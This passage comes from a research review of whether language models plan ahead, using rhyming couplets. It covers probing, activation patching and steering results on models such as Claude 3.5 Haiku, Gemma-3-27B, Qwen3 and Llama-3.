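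Much of what a myopic network loses may not be planning. Rofin and colleagues give an example in which a network reads random tokens and then has to produce the token that most often followed "A". It can do this by storing the previous token at each position and later finding the positions where the stored token is "A". No myopic network learned the task, because the stored tokens don't help predict the next random token. But they are a record of text the network has already read, not a plan for later text. Grammar, by contrast, did not depend on pre-caching in the story models, where probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with and without it.

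Rofin and colleagues also identify a source of seemingly useless features that Wu and colleagues did not analyse, which they call circuit sharing. Because all positions share the same weights, a computation that training develops for one position also runs at others. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, circuit sharing contributed more than pre-caching to the representation of squares that did not affect the next legal move. Similarly, a network that has to find a word in "-ight" at the end of a line may run part of the same computation at the newline. A probe could then decode "night" there even if no later position ever used it. This is an extrapolation from Othello, but it gives another reason not to treat a decodable word as a stored plan.

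Retraining a large model in these ways takes a lot of compute, so Rofin and colleagues used interventions to study Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They removed one feature at a time at a single position and divided the total change in the predictions at later positions by the change in the next-token prediction. The text stayed the same, so this ratio excludes effects carried by the text. Features with very high or very low ratios were often related to code or other formal text. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and found that these maps relied less on features with high ratios. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result does suggest that much of what probes can detect about upcoming text is a by-product of next-token prediction. But it is a correlation across many features in general text, and a few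 features that carry a rhyme would hardly affect it.

Another way to test whether predicting the next token competes with preparing information for later ones is to change the architecture. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) insert an extra token after every text token and have the network make its prediction there. Later positions can always read the vectors at the original tokens, but can read those at the inserted tokens only within a short window. This lowered the loss at every size they tried, by 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.68 billion. Part of the gain comes from the extra computation. In a control with the same computation, the inserted tokens do both jobs, and the separated design beats this control by only 0.019 to 0.021 nats at every size. So predicting and preparing conflict somewhat, but this comparison gives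 no sign that the conflict grows with model size.

In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) examined what such separated networks store. Some attention heads record each position's previous token, and the heads that make predictions search those records, much as in the "A" task. Kim then built a version in which every prediction layer can read the final layer of the stored state, which ordinary attention does not allow. Its loss was 0.042 to 0.079 nats lower than that of a standard transformer with the same computation and the same number of non-embedding parameters. The recent work strengthens the case that networks benefit from preparing information for later tokens, but the clearest examples of that information are records of earlier text, not choices about later text.

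### Does teacher forcing weaken the pressure to plan?

In the training described so far, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own output, a practice called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that this can prevent a network from learning to look ahead.

The test uses a graph in which $d$ separate paths lead away from a start node. The network reads a shuffled list of the connections, the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path to the goal. Only the first node after the start is hard to choose, because the network has to trace the right path back from the goal. It can copy each later node from the connection that contains the previous one. Training always supplies the correct previous node, so the network quickly learns this short cut. From then on, only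 the loss on the first node provides a training signal about the route as a whole. If choosing that node takes $l$ steps and each could be any of $|C|$ operations, there are $|C|^l$ combinations, and a nearly correct one scores no better than a wrong one.

The networks failed as predicted. Small and large GPT-2-style transformers, and a network with the Mamba architecture, fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but found the right path in only about one in $d$ new graphs, the rate expected by chance. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the networks almost always followed that path to its end. Training networks to write the path backward from the goal raised accuracy sharply. Hiding the correct answer tokens during training also helped on some of the easier graphs.

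Later experiments show that transformers can sometimes overcome this failure. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on a continuous stream of new graphs, with a loss on predicting both the graph description and the answer. The transformers learned the task, but the number of examples they needed rose steeply with the size of the graph. Models that can fill in an answer in any order needed far fewer examples and worked backward from the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces the original failure but reports success when a network learns one fixed graph in its weights and has to find paths to new goals in it. Teacher forcing therefore makes this kind of look-ahead hard to learn, at least when the graph is in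 the prompt, but not impossible.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the argument extends to stories, where an author may settle a backstory before writing the conflict that comes earlier in the text. Verse is probably an easier case than their graphs. In training, the network sees "dawn would end the" before it has to predict "night", which reduces the need for a plan. But a poet heading for "night" is more likely to have written "dawn", so a network that has "-ight" available can also predict "dawn" better. Training can therefore reward using the rhyme early in the line because it helps predict the current word, although the network could get the rhyme from "fright" each time.

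### Could reinforcement learning strengthen it?

Teacher forcing also leaves one route without a direct reward. The loss at "night" can improve what the network stores while it reads "dawn", but it cannot reward the network for choosing "dawn", because the word came from the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and receives a reward $R$ for the result. The basic rule, REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction

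$$\mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Rewarding a couplet for rhyming makes every word in it more likely. This could affect how the model rhymes in two ways, both conjectural. The gradient for each word still passes through attention to earlier positions, so the training might strengthen a plan stored at the newline. It might equally teach the model to choose early words that make a rhyme easy, which would strengthen an effect carried by the text itself.

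Experiments on the graph task give the idea only limited support. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) further trained models that had learned the short cut. REINFORCE left them no better than chance, perhaps because a model that almost always follows the short cut has difficulty unlearning it. Two methods that estimate the eventual reward of each possible next token nearly solved the task, but they use a separate value model to guide the original model without changing its weights, so their success does not show that the original model learned to plan. A theoretical analysis, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), is more favourable. It attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning over training on fixed answers mainly to exploration, but also finds that the basic reinforcement learning method makes a model's answers less varied.

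These results measure whether models reach the goal, but not where they keep information about it. To test this for rhyme, researchers could make the same newline edits before and after reinforcement learning and compare the effects on identical second lines. A higher rate of rhyming would not show where the model keeps the information, since it might have learned to choose early words that make rhyming easier.

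## Do Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B keep the rhyme at the newline?

Training can reward a network for storing useful information at the newline, but only experiments on trained models can show whether they use that information to write a couplet. The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The broadest patching comparison covers fourteen open models, and an edit at the newline regularly changes the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

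### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most probable token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the causes of "rabbit" back through the transcoder's features, they found that an important group of them was active at the newline, before the second line began. They had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning adding up to favour "rabbit" only at the last moment.

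Features at the token "it" activate features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et". These activate features at the newline for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidates then strengthen features at the last position of the line that promote the output "rabbit". Other features represent parts of a possible ending, such as an "ab" sound that matches "grab". The newline therefore contains information about words that could end the second line, as well as how the first line ended, although both candidates are active and the choice between them is still open.

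Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing or injecting planned words and rhymes at the newline, which strongly changed the probability of the last word. They seem to have kept the rest of the second line fixed, because they describe a later experiment as the same interventions with the model generating the whole line again. If so, the edit must have affected the last word through activations, since the words in between did not change.

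They then tried the edit at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". The "green" feature came from another poem and responds to the word in many contexts, even when it is misspelt. Only the edit at the newline had an effect, which is notable because edits usually have the most effect just before the output. However, the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so edits elsewhere could add "green" but had no existing plan to suppress. The sweep also used features for planned words, so it did not test whether later positions read the sound of "grab it" directly. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the activations at the last word of the first line, although Lindsey's graph does trace a path from that word to the newline.

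Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence of backward planning. They traced the causes of the word "like" in the middle of the line and found the same "rabbit" features, which act on "like" through features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". When they let the model rewrite the entire line, with 500 samples for each intervention, the line's structure changed to fit the new ending, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". A single look-up just before the rhyme therefore can't fully explain how the model wrote this couplet.

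### What the 70% counts

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. They report that the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That would be 35 of 50 if they tried each word once in each poem, but they do not break the figure down. The 70% may also include words with nearly the same meaning. For the first line "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," one of the listed successes for "rabbit" is "Soft and slow like a timid hare," though this example may be a mistake.

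The 70% measures how often the end of the line follows what the researchers injected at the newline. It is not the share of poems that Haiku plans, or a rate of rhyming, since "green" rhymes with neither "light" nor "fall" and the model had to give up the couplet's rhyme to write it. The result is still informative because the researchers left the first line intact. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the unedited model ended its line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The injected word outweighed whatever later positions could still read from "light".

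How much this shows about an ordinary run depends on the strength of the injection, which Jacopin notes the paper doesn't document. A strong enough edit might override a look-up that normally decides the rhyme. The figure also combines the edit's direct effect on the rhyme word with its effect through the earlier words, because the model wrote the whole line under the edit. In one example it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", where "lone white" already made "rabbit" a likely next word.

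Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan, but their results do not favour either explanation. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases in the paper are successes. The poetry experiment therefore shows that Haiku can carry an ending forward from the newline, but not how often it does so.

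### What the method could not see about attention

Lindsey and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed, so their graphs can't show why a head attends to the newline. In another example from their paper, Haiku is asked for the opposite of "small". The features for "opposite" seem to promote "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend, and the method can't trace that influence.

This is a serious gap for the question of storage, because a look-up consists largely of directing attention. Suppose heads at "starving" also attended to the end of the first line because the second line was about to finish. The graph could show a link from "it" to the output, but not what made the heads attend there. The intervention technique has a similar limit. It normally keeps attention at its unedited values, so it tests what the existing attention carries and would miss cases where the newline's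 content helps attract attention.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* has since reported a similar observation in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its method turns an activation into a plain-language description. For a simple couplet, the descriptions give "rabbit" as the planned ending before the model has written it. Like a probe, the method cannot show by itself that later positions use this information.

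### Many models have a readable rhyme at the newline

Ma and Rui looked for the same kind of site with simpler tools that work on any open model. They tested six sizes of Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), four of Gemma-3 (1 to 27 billion) and four of Llama-3 (1 to 70 billion).

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, then removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of these couplets to predict the model's last word from the vector at one position and layer, and tested them on the other 200. As a control, they trained similar probes on general text. The control probes became steadily less accurate with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The newline probes did far better on the couplets, where the rhyme is also eight tokens ahead on average.

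Probes were most accurate at the source word and the newline. Probes in the second line were much less accurate, even though they were closer to the rhyme. This is some evidence against the idea that every word of the second line carries its own copy of the rhyme. The copies could still exist in a form that a linear probe misses, or appear only near the end of the line.

Ma and Rui also compared probe accuracy at the newline with accuracy at the first position of the second line, using the layer where the gap was largest. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest model of each family. Judging by the probes alone, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B all have the rhyme at the newline.

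### Only one of them follows a patched newline

The patching experiments gave very different results. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in different words: "doom" or "dread", "bliss" or "joy", "dark" or "night", "grief" or "pain", and "fright" or "fear". Both prompts in a pair include the same first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so patching the newline can't produce a new rhyme by changing the word right after it. The patch could still act partly through the words the model writes in the rest of the line.

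Ma and Rui patched from the second prompt of each pair into the first and sampled 20 endings per pair. The table gives the share of the 100 endings that had the second prompt's rhyme when they patched every layer of one position.

| Model | Source word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
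| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the newline redirected two thirds of the endings in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in any other model. Patching the source word redirected endings in most models but had little effect in the two smallest Qwen3 models, so their results are weak evidence of where a rhyme might be. With 100 samples, a rate of 7% has a 95% interval of 3% to 14%, so some Qwen3 models may have a weak newline effect, though a few lines could also have the second rhyme by chance. Patching the opening words of the second line had no effect in any model, so none of those positions controls the rhyme alone.

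Five pairs are very few, but Ma and Rui repeated the comparison on the largest model of each family with steering vectors calculated from ten rhymes and 100 prompts per rhyme. Steering at the newline produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of endings across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B. Newline steering did no better than noise in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where steering at the source word worked.

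Maar and colleagues steered 23 models at one position and found a pronounced newline effect in only two, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma 2 9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, which is from the previous generation. Size alone probably does not explain the effect, since it appears in a model with 9 billion parameters but not in others with 12, 32 and 70 billion. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training is the cause. Jacopin found no newline site in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

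Another observation by Maar and colleagues suggests that the newline has a special role in Gemma 2 9B even without steering. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that breaks a vector down into a small number of active features. One feature responds to words that rhyme with "night". In 100 sampled couplets with that rhyme, it was also systematically active at the newline after the first line, but not at the newline after the second, where no rhyme is due. In Llama 3.1 8B, where steering at the newline fails, a similar feature showed no such activity.

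### The handoff near layer 30

Patching one layer at a time shows how the rhyme gets to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. In the lower layers, patching the source word changes the rhyme, but patching the newline does not. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the source word drops sharply while the effect at the newline rises, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff.

This pattern is expected if the newline copies the rhyme from the source word at around layer 30. A patch at the source word would then work only below that layer, and a patch at the newline only above it. Since steering still worked at layer 40, later positions must read from the newline in the top third of the network.

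Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have no such crossover. Patches at the source word work at every layer, while patches at the newline work at none. Later positions must therefore read the source word in the upper layers too.

To find the heads that do the copying in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one head at a time at the newline, which changed nothing measurable. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the newline attends to the source word through them. In three heads, nearly all of the newline's attention goes to the source word, with weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. Replacing these three together still had almost no effect. When they replaced the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, the new rhyme appeared in 46% of endings. Apparently the remaining heads supply enough of the old rhyme to preserve it until most of the group has been replaced.

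That test has a weakness: the replacement outputs come from a run in which the whole prompt differs, so they could carry information from elsewhere. Ma and Rui therefore used two-stage path patching, which isolates one route:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the source word's vector replaced by the one for "fear", and saved what the five heads wrote at the newline.
2. They ran the original "fright" prompt again and inserted only those saved outputs.

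The source word was intact in the second run, and the five outputs could differ from normal only because of what the heads had read at that word. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of endings, 90% of the 63% that Ma and Rui got by replacing the newline's entire vector at the best layer. It never appeared with random sets of heads or with heads chosen for their attention to the comma. The 90% figure is uncertain because its interval, based on only five pairs, extends past 100%, and because the rate of new rhymes fell to 32% when they included fifteen heads.

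These heads carry information about the rhyme into the newline, but Ma and Rui did not identify the heads that carry it from there to the end of the second line.

### What it means when an edit overrules the source word

A model with a patched newline can still attend to the intact "fright". If it took its rhyme from that word, it would write an "-ight" word such as "night", but Gemma-3-27B more often wrote an "-ear" word. The simplest explanation is that later positions give more weight to the rhyme at the newline than to the source word. Unlike the injection result in Haiku, this one does not depend on a chosen strength.

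However, the newline does not always determine the rhyme. At layer 33 the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, so the balance between the newline and the source word may depend on the couplet. Patching every layer gave 85% at the source word and 67% at the newline, which suggests that the source word can still influence the rhyme when it is left intact. This evidence is rough because the published intervals for the two figures treat all 100 endings as independent, although they come from just five pairs.

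In the test that gave 85%, the newline copies the new rhyme from the source word, so both positions end up with "-ear". The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model reads the rhyme directly from the source word. To separate the two effects, one could reverse the newline patch by patching the source word at every layer while holding the newline at its original state. If the newline dominates, the model should usually keep the old rhyme.

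In the other models, the rhyme still follows the intact source word when the newline is patched. Ma and Rui patched all the newline's layers, so they can't have missed the right layer or direction. The information their probes found at the newline is not enough to override the source word's effect. Later positions might still read it as a weak second copy, but the simpler explanation is that the newline just collects information about the word before it.

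Ma and Rui describe these models as relying on the source word "throughout generation", but their patches cannot show this. The patched keys and values are in the cache at every step, so the experiment shows only that the model used them at some point. The model might read the source word at each token of the second line, or only once, just before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's work on Qwen3 suggests something close to the latter. A position in the middle of the line might also read the source word and pass the information to later positions. Patching the opening words cannot rule this out, because the model generates the middle of the line itself, after those words.

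Patching the lower layers of the source word is an even less specific test, since it would also succeed if the model stored a plan. In Gemma-3-27B, a patch at "fright" works because the newline later copies from it. To find out when the other models read the source word, one would have to change its keys and values partway through the line. For example, one could restore the original ones after four words and see which rhyme the model writes.

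### A rhyme or a word?

The two models may not store the same thing. In Haiku, the newline has features for particular words, and suppressing the "rabbit" feature leads to "habit" instead. In Gemma-3-27B, the five heads copy something from the source word, which could be just its sound. Replacing MLP outputs at the newline produced no new rhymes in 100 endings, so Ma and Rui conclude that attention is responsible for the transfer. The result is also no evidence that the newline's MLPs select a word independently of what the heads copy, though they may well process the sound once it has been copied.

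Maar and colleagues tried to steer the choice of a single word at the newline. After a first line ending in "tight", they steered towards either "night" or "light", which both rhyme with it. This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than they got by steering from one rhyme to another. Only a handful of prompts suggested either word strongly enough to help define the steering vectors, so the vectors may have been poor. But the result suggests that these models mainly set the rhyme at the newline and leave much of the choice of word until later, so what they store there would be more a constraint on the output than a finished plan.

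### Does Gemma-3-27B read the newline when nobody edits it?

Ma and Rui's patches don't show whether the newline influences the rhyme in an ordinary run. The five heads also attend to the source word in unedited runs, so the copying itself is normal, but later positions may not use the copy.

The attention-blocking experiment by Maar and colleagues helps here because it does not insert anything. Gemma-3-27B could still rhyme when either the source word or the newline was blocked, so the newline is not essential. But rhyming without access to the source word makes sense only if information about that word was already stored at the newline and the second line got the rhyme from there. The newline's natural state is therefore usable. The words leading up to the rhyme pointed to it most strongly when both positions were visible, which suggests that an ordinary run uses both. Still, blocking the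 source word may make the model rely on the newline more than it normally does.

Ma and Rui propose causal scrubbing as one way to settle this. The method replaces an activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is correct. For example, the newline after "fright" could receive the vector from an unrelated line ending in "light". If the rhyme is the only information later positions use from the newline, the second line should rhyme as well as before. They also suggest steering the five heads directly. Neither test would show how far the result extends beyond rhyme, the only task they studied. In prose or code, there may be no single token where a model could store a constraint on what comes next.

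## Do other models look the rhyme up again near the end of the line?

Ma and Rui's patches show that most open models take the rhyme from the source word, but only after reading past it. Hanna and Ameisen found that near the end of the second line, the larger Qwen3 models attend back to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound from there.

### The couplet circuit in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen analysed five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using a separate transcoder for each layer. Qwen3-32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each of the five models wrote a second line under greedy decoding. Qwen3-14B produced a perfect rhyme for about 60% of the lines and matched at least the vowel for about 80%. Hanna and Ameisen then took up to 100 rhyming couplets per model and traced what had caused the rhyme word.

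In one of them, Qwen3-14B follows "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit works roughly like this:

1. At "stayed", some features mark the end of a line of poetry and others represent the word's sound. No single feature stands for "-ayed". Some represent the vowel and others the final "d".
2. The model begins the second line with little use of these sound features.
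3. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active. Attention heads now attend to "stayed", drawn by the end-of-line features there, and copy its sound into the second line.
4. The sound features stay active at the following positions until they help produce "laid". End-of-line features then lead the model to write a full stop and a line break.

Hanna and Ameisen think that, in attention, the near-end features shape the query, the end-of-line features shape the key, and the value carries the sound. Their graphs keep attention fixed, so they tested this by intervening on couplets that the model had rhymed correctly.

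The near-end features control when the model rhymes. Multiplying them by 5 from the third token of the second line onward made every model above 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two tokens early. Some lines rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Multiplying the features by −5 reduced the rhyming rate in these models from 100% to below 20%, although the lines remained fluent. Suppressing the end-of-line features at the source word had a similar effect, which is consistent with later positions needing them to find that word. But an edit that large might also disturb the sound features at the same position, so this result is harder to interpret.

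Hanna and Ameisen also looked for the attention heads involved. They picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the near-end features, and moved that attention to the start of the prompt. The models rhymed much less than before, but still 20 to 30 percentage points more often than after the feature edits. These heads seem to account for part of the drop in rhyming caused by the feature edits, and other heads or other effects of the near-end features presumably account for the rest.

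The model looks up the sound of "stayed", a word in the prompt, only after it infers from the text so far that the line is about to end. A rhyme chosen at the newline and kept active would have been in use from the first words of the second line, so the model is recomputing its plan.

However, the model looks up the sound before the last possible moment, since the sound features are active at several positions before the rhyme. Each position has its own vector, so the model has to put the sound into each one. It might attend to "stayed" again at every position. Or it might copy the sound to later positions from the ones just before them, which would mean it stores the sound briefly within the second line. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

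### Replacing the sound at the source word

To test whether the sound features determine the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen edited them at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3. They then inserted the sound features of a randomly chosen couplet with a different rhyme, at 7 times their original strength. With this edit in place, the model wrote a new second line.

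The 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models ended the line with a perfect rhyme for the new sound in about 40% of cases, or 60% if words that shared only the vowel are included. Hanna and Ameisen edited only couplets that the model had already rhymed, so the rate without the edit was 100%. They compare the 40% with the normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which makes the edit look quite successful, but that rate covers all the first lines. Even a perfect edit would probably not reach 100%, because the model may fail to find a suitable word for the new sound.

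The edit was also incomplete. Hanna and Ameisen automatically classified a feature as a sound feature if at least seven of the ten tokens that activate it most strongly began with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. They say this rule is fairly precise but misses many relevant features, so the edit probably left some of the old sound in place and omitted some of the new one.

The result is evidence of forward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. It is also consistent with a look-up near the end of the line, because a model that doesn't use the edited sound until then will still be able to read it from the cache.

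### Giving the edited line back to the model

If the edit also led the model to prepare for the new rhyme, the words it wrote should make that rhyme easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by having the model finish both the original line and the steered one, each with and without the edited activations.

| Unfinished second line | Edit on: new rhyme | Edit off: original rhyme |
|---|---|---|
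| Original line | About 40% in the larger models | Near 100% |
| Line written under the edit | About the same | Near 60% in all models |

With the edit on, the new words made almost no difference to the last word. In the earlier notation, $R_{10}$ is about equal to $R_{11}$, so activations carry nearly all of the effect.

With the edit off, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, even though they were finishing a line they had written under the edit. If the edit worked through the text already written, they would have continued towards the new rhyme. The results don't include $R_{01}$, the share of new rhymes in this condition, but it can be at most about 40% and is probably much lower, since some of the remaining endings will rhyme with neither sound.

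The fall from nearly 100% to 60% doesn't necessarily mean that the steered words discourage the original rhyme. As Hanna and Ameisen point out, the first figure is so high because of how they selected the couplets. They used only couplets that had rhymed, and greedy decoding is deterministic, so the model will almost always write the same last word again when given its own unedited line. Almost any other line would score lower, whether or not an edit had shaped it.

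A fairer baseline would be a second line that the model sampled without any edit and that was not selected for its rhyme. Qwen3-14B rhymes only about 60% of the time on unselected couplets, so such a line might do no better than the steered one. This comparison is rough because the selected couplets may be easier to rhyme than the rest.

In the larger models, an edit at the source word also changes words in the middle of the line, but those changes do little to prepare for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many opening tokens the steered line shared with the original. In the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered line departed from the original sooner than a randomly sampled, unedited line did. In the two smallest models, steering changed the words no more than sampling did.

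This seems at odds with a circuit that doesn't use the sound until the line is half finished. One possible explanation is that setting the sound feature to 7 times its normal strength makes it affect early positions where it normally has no noticeable influence.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models show no strong backward planning in couplets. The two largest models show faint signs of it, as they reached the new rhyme slightly more often after the steered words than after the original ones. Hanna and Ameisen also found features for a particular word rather than a sound in a small minority of Qwen3-14B's couplets. For example, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

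The researchers amplified such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories, to test whether the features shape the words before their target. "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night", and a feature for "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models adapted the preceding words more often. Even in Qwen3-14B, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, were coherent and led up to it. If the mechanism also operates in ordinary couplets, it covers a phrase of two or three words rather than a whole line.

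### Planning one word ahead

The evidence for backward planning is much stronger when the model only has to plan one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should be followed by "an accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was the right article.

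At the position of "is", the larger models have active features for the coming noun, which activate further features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set the noun features to zero in cases the model had got right, and the probability of "an" fell. Multiplying the features by 5 in cases it had got wrong raised the probability sharply. Neither edit had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models favour anyway. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

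These results could arise even if the model doesn't use the noun to choose its article. The vector for "accountant" might point partly towards "an" and raise that word's score as a side effect. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits with all the other features frozen, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. The effect became much weaker, and amplifying the features now did harm as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as the ones that promote "an".

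Another possible objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and is just starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen answer this with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is", where the verb has to agree with the 1 that comes next. Features for the number raise the probability of "is" in much the same way, and the model is much less likely to treat "is 1" as a single unit.

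These experiments, the clearest case of backward planning in Qwen3, show that the model represents a noun before writing it and uses that representation to choose the article before the noun. They do not show whether the model stores the representation. The noun features were active at "is", where the model predicts the article, and Hanna and Ameisen measured their effect on the article. When the model predicts the noun at the next position, it could read "accountant" from "is" or derive it again from the description.

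### What grows with scale

Models that fail to write "an" can often still produce the noun that should follow it. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters gave the intended noun more than 80% of the time, and smaller ones did moderately well. On the counting task, small models wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. These models cannot use the upcoming word early enough to make the words before it agree.

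This ability emerges gradually as models get larger. The 0.6-billion- and 1.7-billion-parameter models have few active features for the coming noun. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models have many when they choose "an" correctly and far fewer when they don't. Qwen3-14B has many in both cases. Amplifying these features corrects many failures in the mid-sized models, so those models must already have connections from the noun features to the article but don't activate the noun features strongly enough.

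The ability is also uneven across tasks. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" depends on the coming noun, the models had few features for that noun, and editing those features had little effect. Results were better for Chinese measure words, which vary with the noun they precede. Replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another changed the measure word to match in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest, although this test used only ten sentences. Hanna and Ameisen think these differences mean that models learn to plan one common pattern at a time, and only after they have run out of simpler ways to reduce their loss.

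For couplets, larger models are mainly better at looking up the rhyme. Larger Qwen3 models rhyme more often, and when the sound at the source word is edited, their rhymes follow the edit more reliably. In their patching experiments, Ma and Rui found no sign that Qwen3 moves towards storing its rhyme at the newline as it grows, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

### Steering 23 models at one position

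Maar and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, testing base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they used 85 first lines to calculate steering vectors and 20 others to test them, with 50 sampled couplets per line. Each edit changed one position in one layer, and they reported the position and layer that worked best.

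Steering at the source word changed the rhyme in every model, usually in the lower layers. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes. The exceptions were Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, two base models that rhyme poorly even without steering. All the models therefore have usable information about the rhyme sound at the source word, but few have it at the newline, where steering worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

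Maar and colleagues found more backward planning than Hanna and Ameisen did. When Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, all 23 models completed the remaining words with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. So the words before the rhyme make it more likely, and steering changes which rhyme they lead to.

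The two sets of results differ partly because the tests differ. With the first line deleted, no source word competes with the remaining words, so even a weak effect from them can be detected. Maar and colleagues also compared their result with chance, which is an easier test to pass than requiring the steered words to add to the effect of an edit that is still active.

A model could pass both tests by looking the rhyme up late. If it looks up "-ain" three or four words before the end of the line, it can still write "sun and" before "rain". Those words would favour the new rhyme after the first line was removed, even though the model had planned nothing at the newline.

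Some of the changes under steering come earlier than that. In one example, Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight" and compared its predictions with and without steering on the same unsteered line. After the first word, "Now", steering changed the most probable next token from "it" to "all". The overall distribution barely changed, so the two words must have had similar probabilities. The distribution changed more at a comma later in the line. A change in the most probable token can therefore make planning seem to start before it has most of its effect.

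### Constant attention, late use

In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a mechanism that is hard to classify as either storing the rhyme or looking it up. They steered the model at the newline and examined places around the middle of the second line where the steered and unsteered versions start to differ. For instance, after "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", both versions begin the second line with "Soaring above". The unsteered model continues with "where true joy will sing", while the model steered towards "-ight" continues with "bathed in golden light".

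Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, account for most of this effect. Maar and colleagues ran the model without steering, replacing only these heads' outputs at the last token with those from the steered run. This recovered 93% of the change in the logit difference between the two continuations in the "Soaring above" example, and between 59% and 89% in three other couplets. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turned the information into predictions of particular words.

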